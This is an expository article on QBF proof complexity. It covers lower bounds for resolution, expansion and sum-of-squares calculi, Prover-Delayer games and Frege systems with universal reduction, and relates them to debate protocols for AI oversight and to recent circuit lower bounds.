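Q-resolution cannot resolve on a universal variable. Removing fₖ from a long clause requires either (uₖ ∨ fₖ) or (¬uₖ ∨ fₖ), and both add a literal of uₖ to the clause. Universal reduction can't delete the early u variables while yₙ or zₙ remains in the clause, because those existential variables come later in the prefix. The clause therefore accumulates either uₖ or ¬uₖ for each round k of the game, and Q-resolution needs at least 2ⁿ lines.

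For years this lower bound was something of an anomaly, because each move is a copied bit and the formulas contain no hard problem of ordinary logic. Cost doesn't explain it directly either. Each universal block has a single variable, so no block can need more than two replies. Beyersdorff and colleagues bring out the hidden cost in two steps:

1. Give each uₖ a twin vₖ, and add the matching literal of vₖ wherever uₖ occurs. Resolving on uₖ would now leave vₖ and ¬vₖ in the same clause, so universal resolution becomes useless. QU-resolution needs refutations of the doubled formula that are as long as Q-resolution's refutations of the original.
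2. Move all n twins to the last universal block. Choosing later only helps the universal player, and any refutation of the doubled formula remains a refutation of the new one. In the new formula, that player has to copy z₁…zₙ into the twins in a single reply, so the cost is 2ⁿ.

The cause is therefore the same as for the equality formulas, except that the original prefix spreads the replies over n rounds. The original family remains hard even with the richer expansion rules of IR-calc, which simulates ∀Exp+Res. Beyersdorff and colleagues prove this hardness by a separate counting argument in the paper that compares eight resolution systems.

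### Replies that weak circuits cannot compute

A formula with one universal variable has cost at most 2, so counting replies gives only a trivial bound. Its refutations can still be long if the winning rule does not suit the type of strategy that they yield. Beyersdorff, Chew and Janota (2015), in *Proof Complexity of Resolution-based QBF Calculi*, built the parity formulas to exploit this. The prefix is ∃x₁…xₙ ∀u ∃t₁…tₙ, and the matrix contains clauses for the following conditions, where ⊕ means "exclusive or":

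- t₁ = x₁
- tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ, for each i from 2 to n
- u ≠ tₙ

The t variables keep a running total, so tₙ is the parity of the x variables, which is 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1. The universal player's only winning strategy is to set u to this parity. A player with an ordinary computer needs n − 1 "exclusive or" operations to compute it.

A Q-resolution refutation, however, yields a list of instructions of the form "if these x variables have these values, set u to 0" (or 1). Parity is hard to express in such a list, because changing any one bit changes the parity. If the first instruction omitted x₃, it would give the same reply to two openings that differ only in x₃, and one of those replies would be wrong. The same is true of every other bit, so the first instruction has to mention all n.

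We can extend this observation to the whole list by fixing each x variable with probability ½, to 0 or 1 with equal chance. An instruction that mentions k variables survives only if none of them receives the wrong value, which has probability (¾)ᵏ. Unless the list is exponentially long, some outcome removes every instruction that mentions at least n/4 variables and leaves more than n/4 variables free. The remaining list must still compute the parity of the free variables, perhaps reversed, but its first instruction omits at least one of them. So a correct list has exponentially many instructions, and the refutation has at least as many reduction steps.

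Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that bounded-depth circuits need exponential size to compute parity. The gates of such a circuit may have any number of inputs, but the number of layers stays fixed as n grows. Håstad's proof also fixes inputs at random, and each round of fixing makes it possible to remove one layer of gates.

∀Exp+Res avoids the problem because its refutations don't have to include a rule for u. It makes two copies of the t variables, one for u = 0 and one for u = 1. Both copies start from the same x₁ and follow the same equations, so a few resolution steps per position show that they agree at t₁, then t₂, and so on up to tₙ. But the condition u ≠ tₙ requires tₙ to be 1 in the copy for u = 0 and 0 in the copy for u = 1, and this contradiction completes a short refutation.

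In merge resolution, which writes strategies into its lines, the format also determines which formulas are hard. Beyersdorff and colleagues, in *Hard QBFs for Merge Resolution*, study a restricted version that stores each strategy as a decision tree. Equality formulas are easy for this version because the tree for each uᵢ tests only xᵢ. Parity formulas are exponentially hard because a tree for parity must test every bit on every branch. The completion-principle formulas, which have short refutations in Q-resolution and ∀Exp+Res, are also exponentially hard for this version because every winning strategy needs a large tree.

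In some other formulas, finding the winning move means solving a famous problem. *Feasible Interpolation for QBF Resolution Calculi* (Beyersdorff, Chew and colleagues, 2016) uses the contradiction that a graph both has and does not have a k-clique, a set of k vertices that are all connected to one another. In a suitable version of the formula, the universal player first chooses which half of the contradiction to attack, and so has to know whether the graph has a k-clique. One can extract from a refutation a circuit that makes this decision using only "and" and "or" gates. Such circuits need exponential size for the clique problem, so the formulas require exponentially long refutations in all the resolution and expansion systems in the paper. The move is hard in a stronger sense than parity, since deciding whether a graph has a k-clique is NP-complete.

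### Sums of squares

*Semi-Algebraic Proof Systems for QBF* extends these lower bounds to systems in which a refutation is a single algebraic identity instead of a sequence of lines. The strongest of the three new systems, Q-SOS (for "sum of squares"), uses identities of the form

∑ qₚ·p + ∑ qᵤ·(1 − 2u) + q + 1 = 0.

The first sum runs over polynomials p that are all zero when the matrix is true. The second runs over the universal variables, and each multiplier qᵤ may contain only variables that come before u in the prefix. The last polynomial, q, is a sum of squares, so it is never negative.

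To see why such an identity proves the formula false, suppose the existential player had a winning strategy and the universal player tossed a fair coin for every move. The first sum would always be zero. The factor 1 − 2u would be 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever had happened before, so the second sum would average to zero. That would leave q + 1, whose average is at least 1, so the identity could not hold.

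A winning strategy for the universal player sets each u according to the sign of qᵤ, and parity is hard to express as the sign of a low-degree polynomial too. Suppose the sign of a polynomial gives the parity of n bits. Averaging the polynomial over all orderings of the bits produces a polynomial in one variable, the number of 1s. It changes sign between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to n, so it has at least n roots and degree at least n. Another theorem in the paper relates degree to size, which gives an exponential lower bound for the parity formulas. Majority, by contrast, can be expressed as the sign of a linear polynomial. For a similar formula in which u must indicate whether at least half of the x variables are 1, the multiplier −x₁ − … − xₙ + n/2 − ¼ is enough, while the QBF version of Polynomial Calculus needs exponential size.

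The equality formulas need exponentially large refutations in Q-SOS as well, although a very simple polynomial has the right sign for copying one bit. The paper describes a different game that helps explain this. Instead of setting u, the universal player names a stake s, which may be negative, and lets the existential player set u. The universal player gains s points if u is 1 and loses s points if u is 0, and wins if the matrix ends up false or the final score is positive. The size of the smallest winning strategy, counted in monomials, equals the smallest possible total size of the multipliers qᵤ in a refutation.

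In an equality formula, the universal player has to finish ahead whenever at least one uᵢ differs from xᵢ. One way to do this is to bet one point that the first bit will differ, double the bet after each loss, and stop after the first win. The rule is simple, but each stake depends on whether all the earlier bits agreed, and writing that condition as a sum of monomials takes exponentially many monomials. The lower bound shows that every other betting strategy that works also has exponential size.

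### Hardness inherited from ordinary logic

Some false QBFs have only long refutations because they contain a hard propositional problem, which has nothing to do with the game. If a formula has only existential variables, Q-resolution works exactly like resolution. The pigeonhole formula, for example, states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole, and every resolution refutation of it is exponentially long. Adding universal variables need not change this. *Reasons for Hardness in QBF Proof Complexity* (Hinde, 2019) points out that joining a pigeonhole formula to some true QBF with "and" gives a hard formula whose alternating quantifiers play no part in the difficulty.

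In *Proof Complexity Modulo the Polynomial Hierarchy*, Chen (2014) objects that such examples show nothing about how a proof system handles alternating quantifiers. They also match practice poorly, since many QBF solvers call a solver for ordinary satisfiability as if that problem were easy.

An NP oracle removes this inherited hardness. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a given type in one step. With an NP oracle, a refutation can add any clause that follows from earlier clauses by ordinary logic, however long the derivation would have been. The pigeonhole formula then has a one-step refutation. Researchers call a lower bound genuine if it still holds when refutations can use the oracle.

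The bounds from cost and capacity still hold because they count only the lines that supply the universal player's replies. The parity bound also holds, because every instruction in the extracted list comes from a universal reduction, which the oracle does not perform. *Semi-Algebraic Proof Systems for QBF* applies the same standard by counting only the monomials in the multipliers of universal variables.

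How much hardness remains depends on the oracle. Chen proves an exponential lower bound that holds even when the oracle can decide QBFs with any fixed number of quantifier blocks. The equality formulas have only three blocks, so a strong enough oracle of this kind refutes them at once. Their hardness comes from quantifiers, but not from a growing number of alternations.

Chen's test has a gap because the oracle can recognise a hard piece of ordinary logic only if few enough quantifier alternations come before it. Hinde combines pigeonhole formulas with those of Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel so that many alternations come before the pigeonhole part. The combined formulas remain exponentially hard in Chen's system, although all the hardness comes from the pigeonhole part.

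Beyersdorff, Hinde and Pich (2017) sort QBF lower bounds into those that come from circuits, those that come from resolution, and genuine QBF bounds. The equality formulas belong to the last class because copying needs no large circuit and they contain no hard propositional part.

In the table below, "exponential" means that refutations have size at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, and "short" means that their size is polynomial in n. *Semi-Algebraic Proof Systems for QBF* proves that Q-SOS simulates QU-resolution, and the Q-SOS entry for the Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel formulas follows from this.

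| Family | Winning strategy | Work for one move | Q-resolution | QU-resolution | ∀Exp+Res | Q-SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Set uᵢ to xᵢ | Copy one bit | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Parity | Set u to x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ | n − 1 "exclusive or" operations | Exponential | Exponential | Short | Exponential |
| Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel | Set uₖ to zₖ | Copy one bit | Exponential | Short | Exponential | Short |

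## Does a long refutation mean a long debate?

A long refutation does not mean a long debate, and the gap between the two is easy to calculate for the equality formulas. The figures in this example are not taken from a published source. They come from applying a known lower bound on refutations to the debate game of Irving and colleagues.

When n = 50, the formula has 150 variables. Alice sets fifty x variables, Bob sets fifty u variables, and Alice then sets fifty t variables. Each move is one bit, so the transcript is 150 bits long. The formula is false, so Bob is the honest debater, and he wins by copying Alice's first fifty bits. By the lower bound of Beyersdorff and colleagues, a QU-resolution refutation of the same formula has at least 2⁵⁰ lines, or roughly 10¹⁵. A program that checked a billion lines a second would need at least 13 days to check it.

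### One path through the game

Irving and colleagues say debates are short because they are "unbranched". Like a single game of Go, a debate follows one path through the tree. In the n = 50 formula, Alice can open in 2⁵⁰ ways. A refutation has to deal with all of them, but Bob has to answer only the opening she chooses.

A transcript therefore proves less than a refutation. Suppose Alice sets every x to 0, Bob copies her, and she sets every t to 0. The judge can see that the long clause is false and so Alice has lost, but not that she would also have lost with any other opening. To conclude that the formula is false, the judge has to assume that Alice played optimally.

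The debate is short because we assume that strong opponents have already searched the rest of the tree, but that assumption can fail. The formula ∀u ∃x (x ∨ u) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u) is true, because Alice can set x to the opposite of u. If she copies u instead, Bob wins, and the two-bit transcript looks just as conclusive as one in which he wins on a false formula. A refutation needs no assumption about anyone's skill, because a program can check every line.

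### Halving a long proof

Debaters may also argue about a proof that one of them has written down. If the proof is a calculation with S steps, each changing one state into the next, they can find a faulty step by halving, as in the midpoint game. They compare their states at the midpoint and continue with the half in which they first disagree. After about log₂ S rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. A proof with a million steps takes 20 rounds, and one with 2⁵⁰ steps takes 50.

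A line in a logical proof can depend on any earlier line, so there is no compact state to compare. The questioner can instead ask whether all the lines up to the midpoint are true. Someone who accepts the starting clauses but rejects the conclusion must reject some line while accepting every line before it, and the questioner can find that line by repeatedly halving the range.

The eight-line refutation of ∃x ∀u ∃t (x ∨ u ∨ ¬t) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬t) ∧ (t) shows how this works and why quantifiers complicate it. Suppose Alice defends the formula with the assignment x = 0, u = 1, t = 1, which satisfies the matrix. She agrees that the first four lines are all true, denies that the first six are, and agrees that the first five are, so three questions lead to line 6, the clause (x). But line 6 follows correctly by universal reduction, and Alice can reject it only because her assignment has the universal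 player make a bad move, u = 1.

### Convicting a liar

For formulas without quantifiers, halving connects the number of questions to the length of proofs. *How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted and Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) introduced a game in which one player claims to have an assignment that makes a tautology false. A tautology is true under every assignment, so the claim is a lie, and the other player tries to expose it. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege* calls the liar Sam the Spoiler and the questioner Pavel the Prover, and Pavel may ask only yes-or-no questions.

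*Efficient adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) describes the game for refutations. In each round the Prover names a formula, and the Liar answers 1 if the supposed assignment makes it true or 0 if it makes it false. The Liar must answer 1 for the formula under dispute and 0 for a plain contradiction. The Prover wins when the answers break a simple rule, for example by making A true and B true but "A and B" false.

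The relevant proofs are Frege proofs, the ordinary textbook kind, whose lines can be any propositional formulas. Given a Frege refutation of size s, the Prover can catch the Liar within K log s rounds, where the constant K depends only on the rules of the Frege system. The Prover uses the halving search to find a rejected line, then asks about the earlier lines from which it follows. If the Liar rejects one of them after accepting a long "and" that included it, the Prover breaks up that "and" with a second search until the contradiction is explicit.

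Conversely, if a Prover can always win within r rounds by asking questions of size at most exponential in r, the winning strategy translates into a refutation of size exponential in r. In *Prover-Adversary games for systems over (non-deterministic) branching programs*, Das and Delkos (2025) describe the logarithm of proof size as proportional to the depth of the strategy. They prove a similar equivalence for proofs whose lines describe branching programs, which compute by testing one variable at a time.

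A proof of length 2^k therefore corresponds to a number of questions that grows only linearly in k, so lower bounds look small when counted in questions. For certain tautologies about permutations, Pudlák and Buss prove that the game lasts at least log n + log log n − O(log log log n) rounds, which is barely more than log n. Khaniki and colleagues still describe strong lower bounds for Frege proofs as beyond current methods.

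This reduces the number of rounds, but the questions can be enormous. Asking whether the first half of a 2⁵⁰-line refutation is true means stating a formula made of 2⁴⁹ lines. The question is short only if both players have access to the refutation and can refer to its lines by number.

The pigeonhole formula shows that a short series of questions can be enough even when the Prover has no refutation to work from. A Liar claims to have put n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two in the same hole. The Prover asks, for each pigeon and each hole, whether that pigeon is in that hole. After n(n + 1) answers, either some pigeon has no hole or two pigeons share one. With n = 50, that takes 2,550 one-bit answers, whereas the length of resolution refutations of the formula grows exponentially with n.

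The Prover's choice of questions matters because a Liar with modest computing power can escape many lines of questioning. Khaniki and colleagues construct a Liar who claims to fit m pigeons into n holes, with m = 2^(n^(1/5)), and who computes answers with circuits of size polynomial in m. The Prover follows a resolution refutation backward from its last line, moving from each rejected line to a rejected premise. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every refutation of size up to 2^(c·n^(1/4)), this Liar escapes with probability at least 9/10. The Prover could still catch the Liar by asking n + 1 of the pigeons about every hole, but the corresponding refutation is too large for the theorem to apply.

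### A questioning game with quantifiers

Beyersdorff, Chew and Sreenivasaiah (2017), in *A game characterisation of tree-like Q-Resolution size*, adapt this kind of game to false QBFs. Their result covers tree-like refutations, which may use each derived clause only once and have to derive it again if they need it later. A Prover questions a Delayer, who pretends that the formula is true. Each round has four parts:

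1. The Prover may set a universal variable for free if no existential variable after it in the prefix currently has a value.
2. The Delayer may volunteer values for existential variables, without scoring.
3. The Prover asks about an existential variable. The Delayer attaches weights p₀ and p₁, which add up to 1, to its two values. The Prover picks a value b, and the Delayer scores log₂(1/p_b) points.
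4. The Prover may erase any values, which makes it possible to set a universal variable differently later.

The Prover wins as soon as a clause of the matrix is false. Since the formula is false, the Prover can always win eventually, and the players compete only over how many points the Delayer collects first. With best play on both sides, the Delayer scores log₂⌈s/2⌉ points, where s is the size of the smallest tree-like Q-resolution refutation. If s counts matrix clauses and resolution steps, ⌈s/2⌉ is the number of leaves on the refutation tree, where each leaf is one use of a matrix clause.

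In the formula with the eight-line refutation, the Prover first asks about x. The Delayer gives both values weight ½ and scores one point. If the Prover picks x = 0, it then sets u to 0, which is allowed because t has no value yet. The Prover next asks about t, and the Delayer scores a second point. Setting t to 1 makes (x ∨ u ∨ ¬t) false, and setting it to 0 makes (t) false. The tree-like refutation has four leaves, because it uses (t) twice and the other two clauses once each, and the Delayer's two points equal log₂ 4.

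The weights account for unbalanced trees. The Delayer's best strategy is to weight each value by the number of leaves in the smallest refutation of what would remain. The Delayer then scores more points when the Prover's choice discards more of the tree. The proof that no Delayer can do better uses a Prover who picks values at random according to the weights. Against this Prover, the Delayer's average score is the entropy of the leaf where the game ends, which is at most the logarithm of the number of leaves.

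For the equality formula with n = 50, the Prover can ask for the fifty x values, copy them into the u variables, and ask about the t variables one by one. This takes at most 100 questions, so the game is short, as the debate was, even though the corresponding tree has 51 × 2⁵⁰ leaves (more than 10¹⁵). A tree of that size lets the Prover hold the Delayer to at most 56 points, and the lower bound on refutations guarantees the Delayer at least 49. These figures are again calculated from the theorems.

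This game still differs from the evaluation game, where nobody can erase a move and a player who chooses badly loses. The score also tracks only tree-like refutations, in which clauses cannot be reused. The formulas of Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel have short QU-resolution refutations, but their tree-like QU-resolution refutations are exponentially long. Chen independently proposed a similar game, in which a Delayer who can guarantee p points forces at least 2ᵖ leaves.

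### How much does the judge have to read?

The judge can read far fewer bits than the transcript contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a function f as the fewest bits a judge can read and still decide f correctly through some debate. This count includes bits of both the input and the transcript. The judge follows a deterministic procedure and chooses each bit based on those already read. The honest debater must be able to win against every opponent. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the definition puts no limit on the transcript's length.

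If a circuit of size s computes f, the debate query complexity of f is at most log₂(s) + 3. A form of cross-examination achieves this bound. Bob, who argues that f(x) = 0, writes down the value of every gate. Alice either accepts this record or names one gate. The judge reads log₂(s) bits for the gate's number and three more for its value and the values of its two inputs. Alice wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if she named the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Bob wins.

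If f(x) is 0, Bob writes the true values and Alice has no error to point to. If f(x) is 1, evaluating every gate correctly gives an output of 1. So either Bob's output is 1 or some gate is wrong, and Alice names that gate.

The same method can check the judge's own work at the end of a longer debate. For the equality formula with n = 50, the judge has to evaluate the matrix:

- Each of the 100 three-literal clauses needs two "or" gates, which makes 200.
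- The long clause needs 49 "or" gates.
- Joining the 101 clauses needs 100 "and" gates.

The total is 349 gates, or 499 with separate gates for the negated variables. In either case a gate's number fits into nine bits, so the judge reads 12 bits instead of 150. With 349 gates, the transcript grows to 508 bits: the original 150, Bob's 349 gate values and Alice's nine-bit number. Strictly speaking, a single fixed formula has a query complexity of zero, since its answer never changes. The 12 bits are the number the judge reads in this protocol, which works the same way for questions with varying inputs.

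Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a bound of depth + 1, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The debaters start at the output gate and work back toward the inputs. At an "and" gate Bob points to an input he says is 0, and at an "or" gate Alice points to one she says is 1, until they reach a variable that the judge can look up. In the n = 50 matrix, Bob names a false clause and Alice names a literal in it. If the long clause has a three-bit name and the others have seven-bit names, ten bits are enough, and Bob doesn't need to write out any gate values.

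### Why the bound is logarithmic

The main theorem is that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve using a polynomial amount of memory and a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the length of the input.

One direction follows from cross-examination. Every problem in PSPACE/poly has a polynomial-length debate judged by a circuit of polynomial size, say nᶜ gates, and cross-examining that circuit takes c log₂ n + 3 queries.

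For the other direction, a judge who makes ℓ queries, each depending on the answers to the earlier ones, can only ever read from a set of at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions. If ℓ = a log₂ n, that is fewer than nᵃ positions. The debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads, because the honest debater can imagine an arbitrary move by the opponent and continue from there. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and the judge's whole procedure fits into a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice string.

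The same count gives a lower bound on ℓ. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to query each of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Randomness barely helps, since a judge who may toss coins and err with probability up to ⅓ still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

### Are 20 queries enough for a million bits?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries", whatever the computational complexity of the problem. The base-2 logarithm of a million is just under 20, so 20 is the lower bound for any function that depends on all its input bits. The upper bound grows with the size of the judge's circuit, from 23 queries for n gates to 43 for n² and 63 for n³. All of these are O(log n), because that notation omits the constant factor in front of the logarithm.

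The number 63 is only an upper bound, but a counting argument, which is not in the paper, shows that some functions in PSPACE/poly need at least 55 queries. Consider functions that use the first 60 input bits to look up an answer in a fixed table. The table has 2⁶⁰ entries, about n³ for a million-bit input, and there are 2^(2⁶⁰) ways to fill it in. The judge's procedure and the order of moves together determine which function the debate decides. Even allowing for every transcript that a judge limited to 54 queries could use, there are fewer than 2^(2⁶⁰) such procedures, so at least one of the tables gives a function that 54 queries cannot decide.

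Naming a natural problem that needs that many queries would be much harder. Proving that a problem in NP has debate query complexity of at least log₂ n + 6, which is 26 for a million-bit input, would show that its circuits need at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n. Both 26 and 63 are tiny compared with a million, so the practical conclusion still holds even though the figure of 20 is not correct in general.

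Cross-examination is also hard to use with a human judge. It requires both debaters to know the judge's circuit, so that one can write out its gates and the other can find a mistake, and nobody has such a circuit for a person's judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, and judges who have to consult human values, among their open problems.

### Debates checked at random

Long before AI safety researchers took up debate, complexity theorists studied judges who read only a small part of one. In a probabilistically checkable debate, the judge tosses coins to decide which bits to read. If the answer is yes, Alice can make the judge accept with certainty, and if it is no, Bob can make the judge reject with at least some fixed probability. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in the 1990s that every problem in PSPACE has such a polynomial-length debate. According to *The Complexity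 of Debate Checking*, by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, the judge uses logarithmically many random bits and reads only a constant number of bits of the debate.

The older result, which needs only a constant number of queries, is consistent with the lower bound of log₂ n − 3 for randomized judges because it counts only the bits the judge reads from the transcript. It lets the judge read the whole question without counting those bits, while debate query complexity includes them.

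The older construction made debates much longer, and Drucker reduced this increase. If the judge in an ordinary debate is a circuit of size s, the checkable version has a transcript of length s times a power of log s. For QBFs, this is nearly proportional to the length of the formula. The debaters encode their moves with an error-resilient code, so that when the answer is no, Bob can keep the transcript far from any transcript the judge should accept. Alice then adds a specially formatted proof that the judge would accept the transcript, and a few random checks are likely to expose a false proof.

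Demirci and colleagues limit the judge's memory instead of the number of bits it reads. Their judge reads the debate once from beginning to end, using polynomial time and logarithmic memory. Such judges can decide only the problems in P without randomness, but every problem in PSPACE with logarithmically many random bits.

### The length of the committed computation

A debate can be long even if the judge reads only a few bits of it. With an input of n = 10⁶ bits and a judge's circuit of n³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits, but one debater first has to write down 10¹⁸ gate values, or 125 petabytes of data. The opponent may have to check all of it to find one wrong gate. Similarly, in cross-examining a written refutation, a 50-bit number can point to any of 2⁵⁰ lines, but someone has to write those lines first. For the n = 50 equality formula, there is no reason to write them, because playing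 the formula's own game takes 150 bits.

All-powerful debaters can write and check these records without effort, and can find the right midpoint or reply without searching. Debaters with limited power cannot count on this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one flawed sub-claim can take on the order of ρᵈ queries when human judgment is a black box, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how sensitive each claim is to errors in the claims below it.

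## How much shorter do refutations get when richer statements are allowed?

Refuting the equality formula with n = 50 takes at least 2⁵⁰ lines in QU-resolution, where every line is a clause. A proof system that also allows lines such as "some xᵢ differs from uᵢ" can refute the same formula in a few hundred lines, even though the universal player's winning strategy is the same.

When debaters argue about a written proof, the statements the judge accepts as steps correspond to the proof system. This comparison is an inference, since no published work appears to make it. If it holds, how much an honest debater must write depends on which statements the judge accepts as well as on the question.

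### Frege systems with universal reduction

Each line of a Frege proof can be any propositional formula. A Frege system has a finite list of axiom schemes, such as A ∨ ¬A, and rules, such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "A implies B". The choice of axioms and rules hardly matters, because all Frege systems simulate one another. *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) credits this result to Reckhow. It also states that the pigeonhole formulas, which are exponentially hard for resolution, have polynomial-size Frege proofs.

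*Frege Systems for Quantified Boolean Logic* (Beyersdorff, Bonacina and colleagues, 2020) extends these systems to QBFs by adding one rule. The rule applies to a line in which a universal variable u comes later in the prefix than every other variable. It replaces u throughout the line with 0, 1, or a formula in variables that come before u. As with universal reduction in Q-resolution, the rule is sound because the other variables in the line already have their values when the universal player sets u. Adding the same rule to resolution gives QU-resolution.

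### A short refutation of the equality formulas

In the nth equality formula, the short clauses (xᵢ ∨ uᵢ ∨ ¬tᵢ) and (¬xᵢ ∨ ¬uᵢ ∨ ¬tᵢ) allow tᵢ to be 1 only if xᵢ differs from uᵢ, and the long clause requires at least one tᵢ to be 1. *Size, Cost, and Capacity* gives a refutation that a Frege system with universal reduction can carry out:

1. For each i, combine the two short clauses into "tᵢ is 0, or xᵢ differs from uᵢ".
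2. Use these n lines to remove the t variables from the long clause, one at a time. The result is "x₁ differs from u₁, or …, or xₙ differs from uₙ".
3. The variable uₙ now comes last in the line. Setting it to 0 turns "xₙ differs from uₙ" into xₙ, and setting it to 1 turns it into ¬xₙ.
4. Resolve these two lines on xₙ. What remains is the line from step 2 without index n.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other indices, until nothing is left and the line is false.

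For n = 2, step 2 gives "x₁ differs from u₁, or x₂ differs from u₂". The first round reduces this to "x₁ differs from u₁", and the second round produces x₁ and ¬x₁, which contradict each other.

With n = 50, the refutation has 101 lines for the matrix, 50 for step 1, 50 for step 2 and three for each of the 50 rounds, or 351 in all. This count treats each combination as one line. Under textbook rules, some combinations would take several lines, but the total would still be proportional to n. The number of symbols grows roughly as n², because the lines also get longer.

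The refutation uses 2n reductions, two for each index. Replacing uₙ with xₙ would take only one reduction for index n, since "xₙ differs from xₙ" is false and can be removed immediately. This replacement corresponds to the universal player's strategy of copying xₙ. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that allowing only 0 and 1 as replacements makes refutations at most polynomially longer.

Expressing step 2 with clauses takes 2ⁿ of them. The statement "some xᵢ differs from uᵢ" is false for exactly 2ⁿ assignments, those in which every uᵢ equals xᵢ. Changing any one variable in such an assignment makes the statement true, so a clause that follows from the statement must mention all 2n variables and rules out only one of the 2ⁿ assignments.

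### Names for new concepts

Extended Frege systems allow a proof to introduce new variables as abbreviations. An extension variable v is defined by v ↔ F, where F is any formula that does not contain v. Later definitions can use earlier ones, so a series of short definitions can describe a circuit gate by gate. In a QBF, each extension variable also needs a place in the prefix. Chew and Slivovsky put v immediately after the variables in F.

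The parity formulas show why it matters where a defined variable sits in the quantifier order. They require u to differ from tₙ, the parity of the x variables. Universal reduction can't remove u from "u differs from tₙ", because tₙ comes after u. But we can define a running parity with new variables, p₁ = x₁ and pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ, which come before u because they depend only on the x variables. A few steps for each i prove that tᵢ equals pᵢ, so u differs from pₙ. Since u is now the last variable in the line, universal reduction can set it to 0, which gives pₙ = 1, and to 1, which gives pₙ = 0. These two results contradict each other. The number of lines in this refutation is proportional to n, whereas QU-resolution needs exponentially many.

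We can remove the names by substituting each definition into the next. The formula for pᵢ is (pᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬xᵢ) ∨ (¬pᵢ₋₁ ∧ xᵢ), which contains pᵢ₋₁ twice, so x₁ occurs 2ⁿ⁻¹ times in the formula for pₙ, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ times for 64 bits. A shorter formula recursively computes the parity of each half of the bits and combines the two results, which takes only 64², or 4,096, variable occurrences. Parity therefore has short refutations in ordinary Frege systems too. Nobody knows whether names can ever shorten a Frege proof by more than a polynomial factor, because nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for Frege proofs of any formula.

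How much richer statements shorten refutations depends on which concepts they can express. Beyersdorff and colleagues study systems whose lines have bounded depth but may include gates that test whether the number of true inputs is divisible by a fixed prime p. The parity formulas have polynomial-size refutations when p = 2, but their refutations are exponentially long when p is any odd prime. More generally, for any two different primes p and q, there are formulas about counting modulo p that are easy to refute with gates for p but exponentially hard with gates for q.

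These bounds come from strategy extraction, which here turns a short refutation into a small circuit built from the gates allowed in the proof. In 1987 Razborov and Smolensky proved that no small circuits of this kind compute these functions.

### What a lower bound for extended Frege would require

Equality and parity are both easy for extended Frege with universal reduction, and nobody has found false QBFs that are provably hard for it. Beyersdorff and colleagues explain why finding them would be such an achievement. They prove that some false QBFs have no polynomial-size refutations in this system if and only if at least one of the following is true:

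- PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, meaning that some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits.
- Some propositional tautologies have no polynomial-size proofs in ordinary extended Frege.

(The same theorem holds for Frege systems without extension variables, with circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth in place of P/poly.)

One direction is fairly direct. Hard tautologies give hard QBFs that contain only existential variables. If a function f in PSPACE has no small circuits, the false formula "there is an x such that, for all u, u equals f(x)" is also hard to refute. The universal player has to choose a u that differs from f(x), and a short refutation would give a small circuit that computes this u.

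For the other direction, suppose both conditions fail, and take any false QBF. Choosing a winning move is a PSPACE problem, so by assumption the universal player has a polynomial-size circuit Cᵢ for each variable uᵢ. The statement "if every uᵢ equals Cᵢ, then the matrix is false" is an ordinary tautology, so, also by assumption, it has a short proof in extended Frege. The refutation assumes the matrix is true, so it can derive "some uᵢ differs from Cᵢ". It then replaces the last universal variable with its circuit, drops that part of the line, and repeats this for each earlier universal variable. This is the refutation of the equality formulas with Cᵢ in place of xᵢ.

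Every refutation in the system can be put into this form with at most a polynomial increase in size. A formula can therefore be hard only if its winning strategies need large circuits or if it is hard to prove that a small circuit wins. Requiring many different but simple replies, which makes the equality formulas hard for clauses, is not enough to make a formula hard here. If the same applies to a debate, an honest debater whose moves are easy to compute needs a long refutation only when the propositional proof that those moves win is long.

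Beyersdorff and colleagues note that the disjunction might be much easier to prove than either of its parts. Someone could, in principle, prove a lower bound for the QBF system without learning which of the two conditions holds.

### The state of the two problems in late 2026

Circuit lower bounds have improved quickly this year, but none of the new bounds places a function outside P/poly. For decades the best lower bounds for explicit functions were small multiples of the input length n. The bibliography of *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) lists bounds of 2.5n, 3n and 3.1n, followed in November by one of about 4n. In the same month, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) extended a superlinear bound by Weis to particular encodings of the satisfiability problem. A superlinear bound grows faster than any fixed multiple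 of n, so this one exceeds the bound of about 5n that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite. But n log n is also superlinear, and the theorem about QBFs requires a bound that exceeds every polynomial.

Superpolynomial lower bounds are known for larger classes. *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026) proves that BPEXP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in exponential time, contains problems without polynomial-size circuits. BPEXP includes PSPACE, but the hard problems may lie outside PSPACE. The recent proofs that VP≠VNP don't settle the question either, because they concern circuits that compute polynomials with arithmetic operations.

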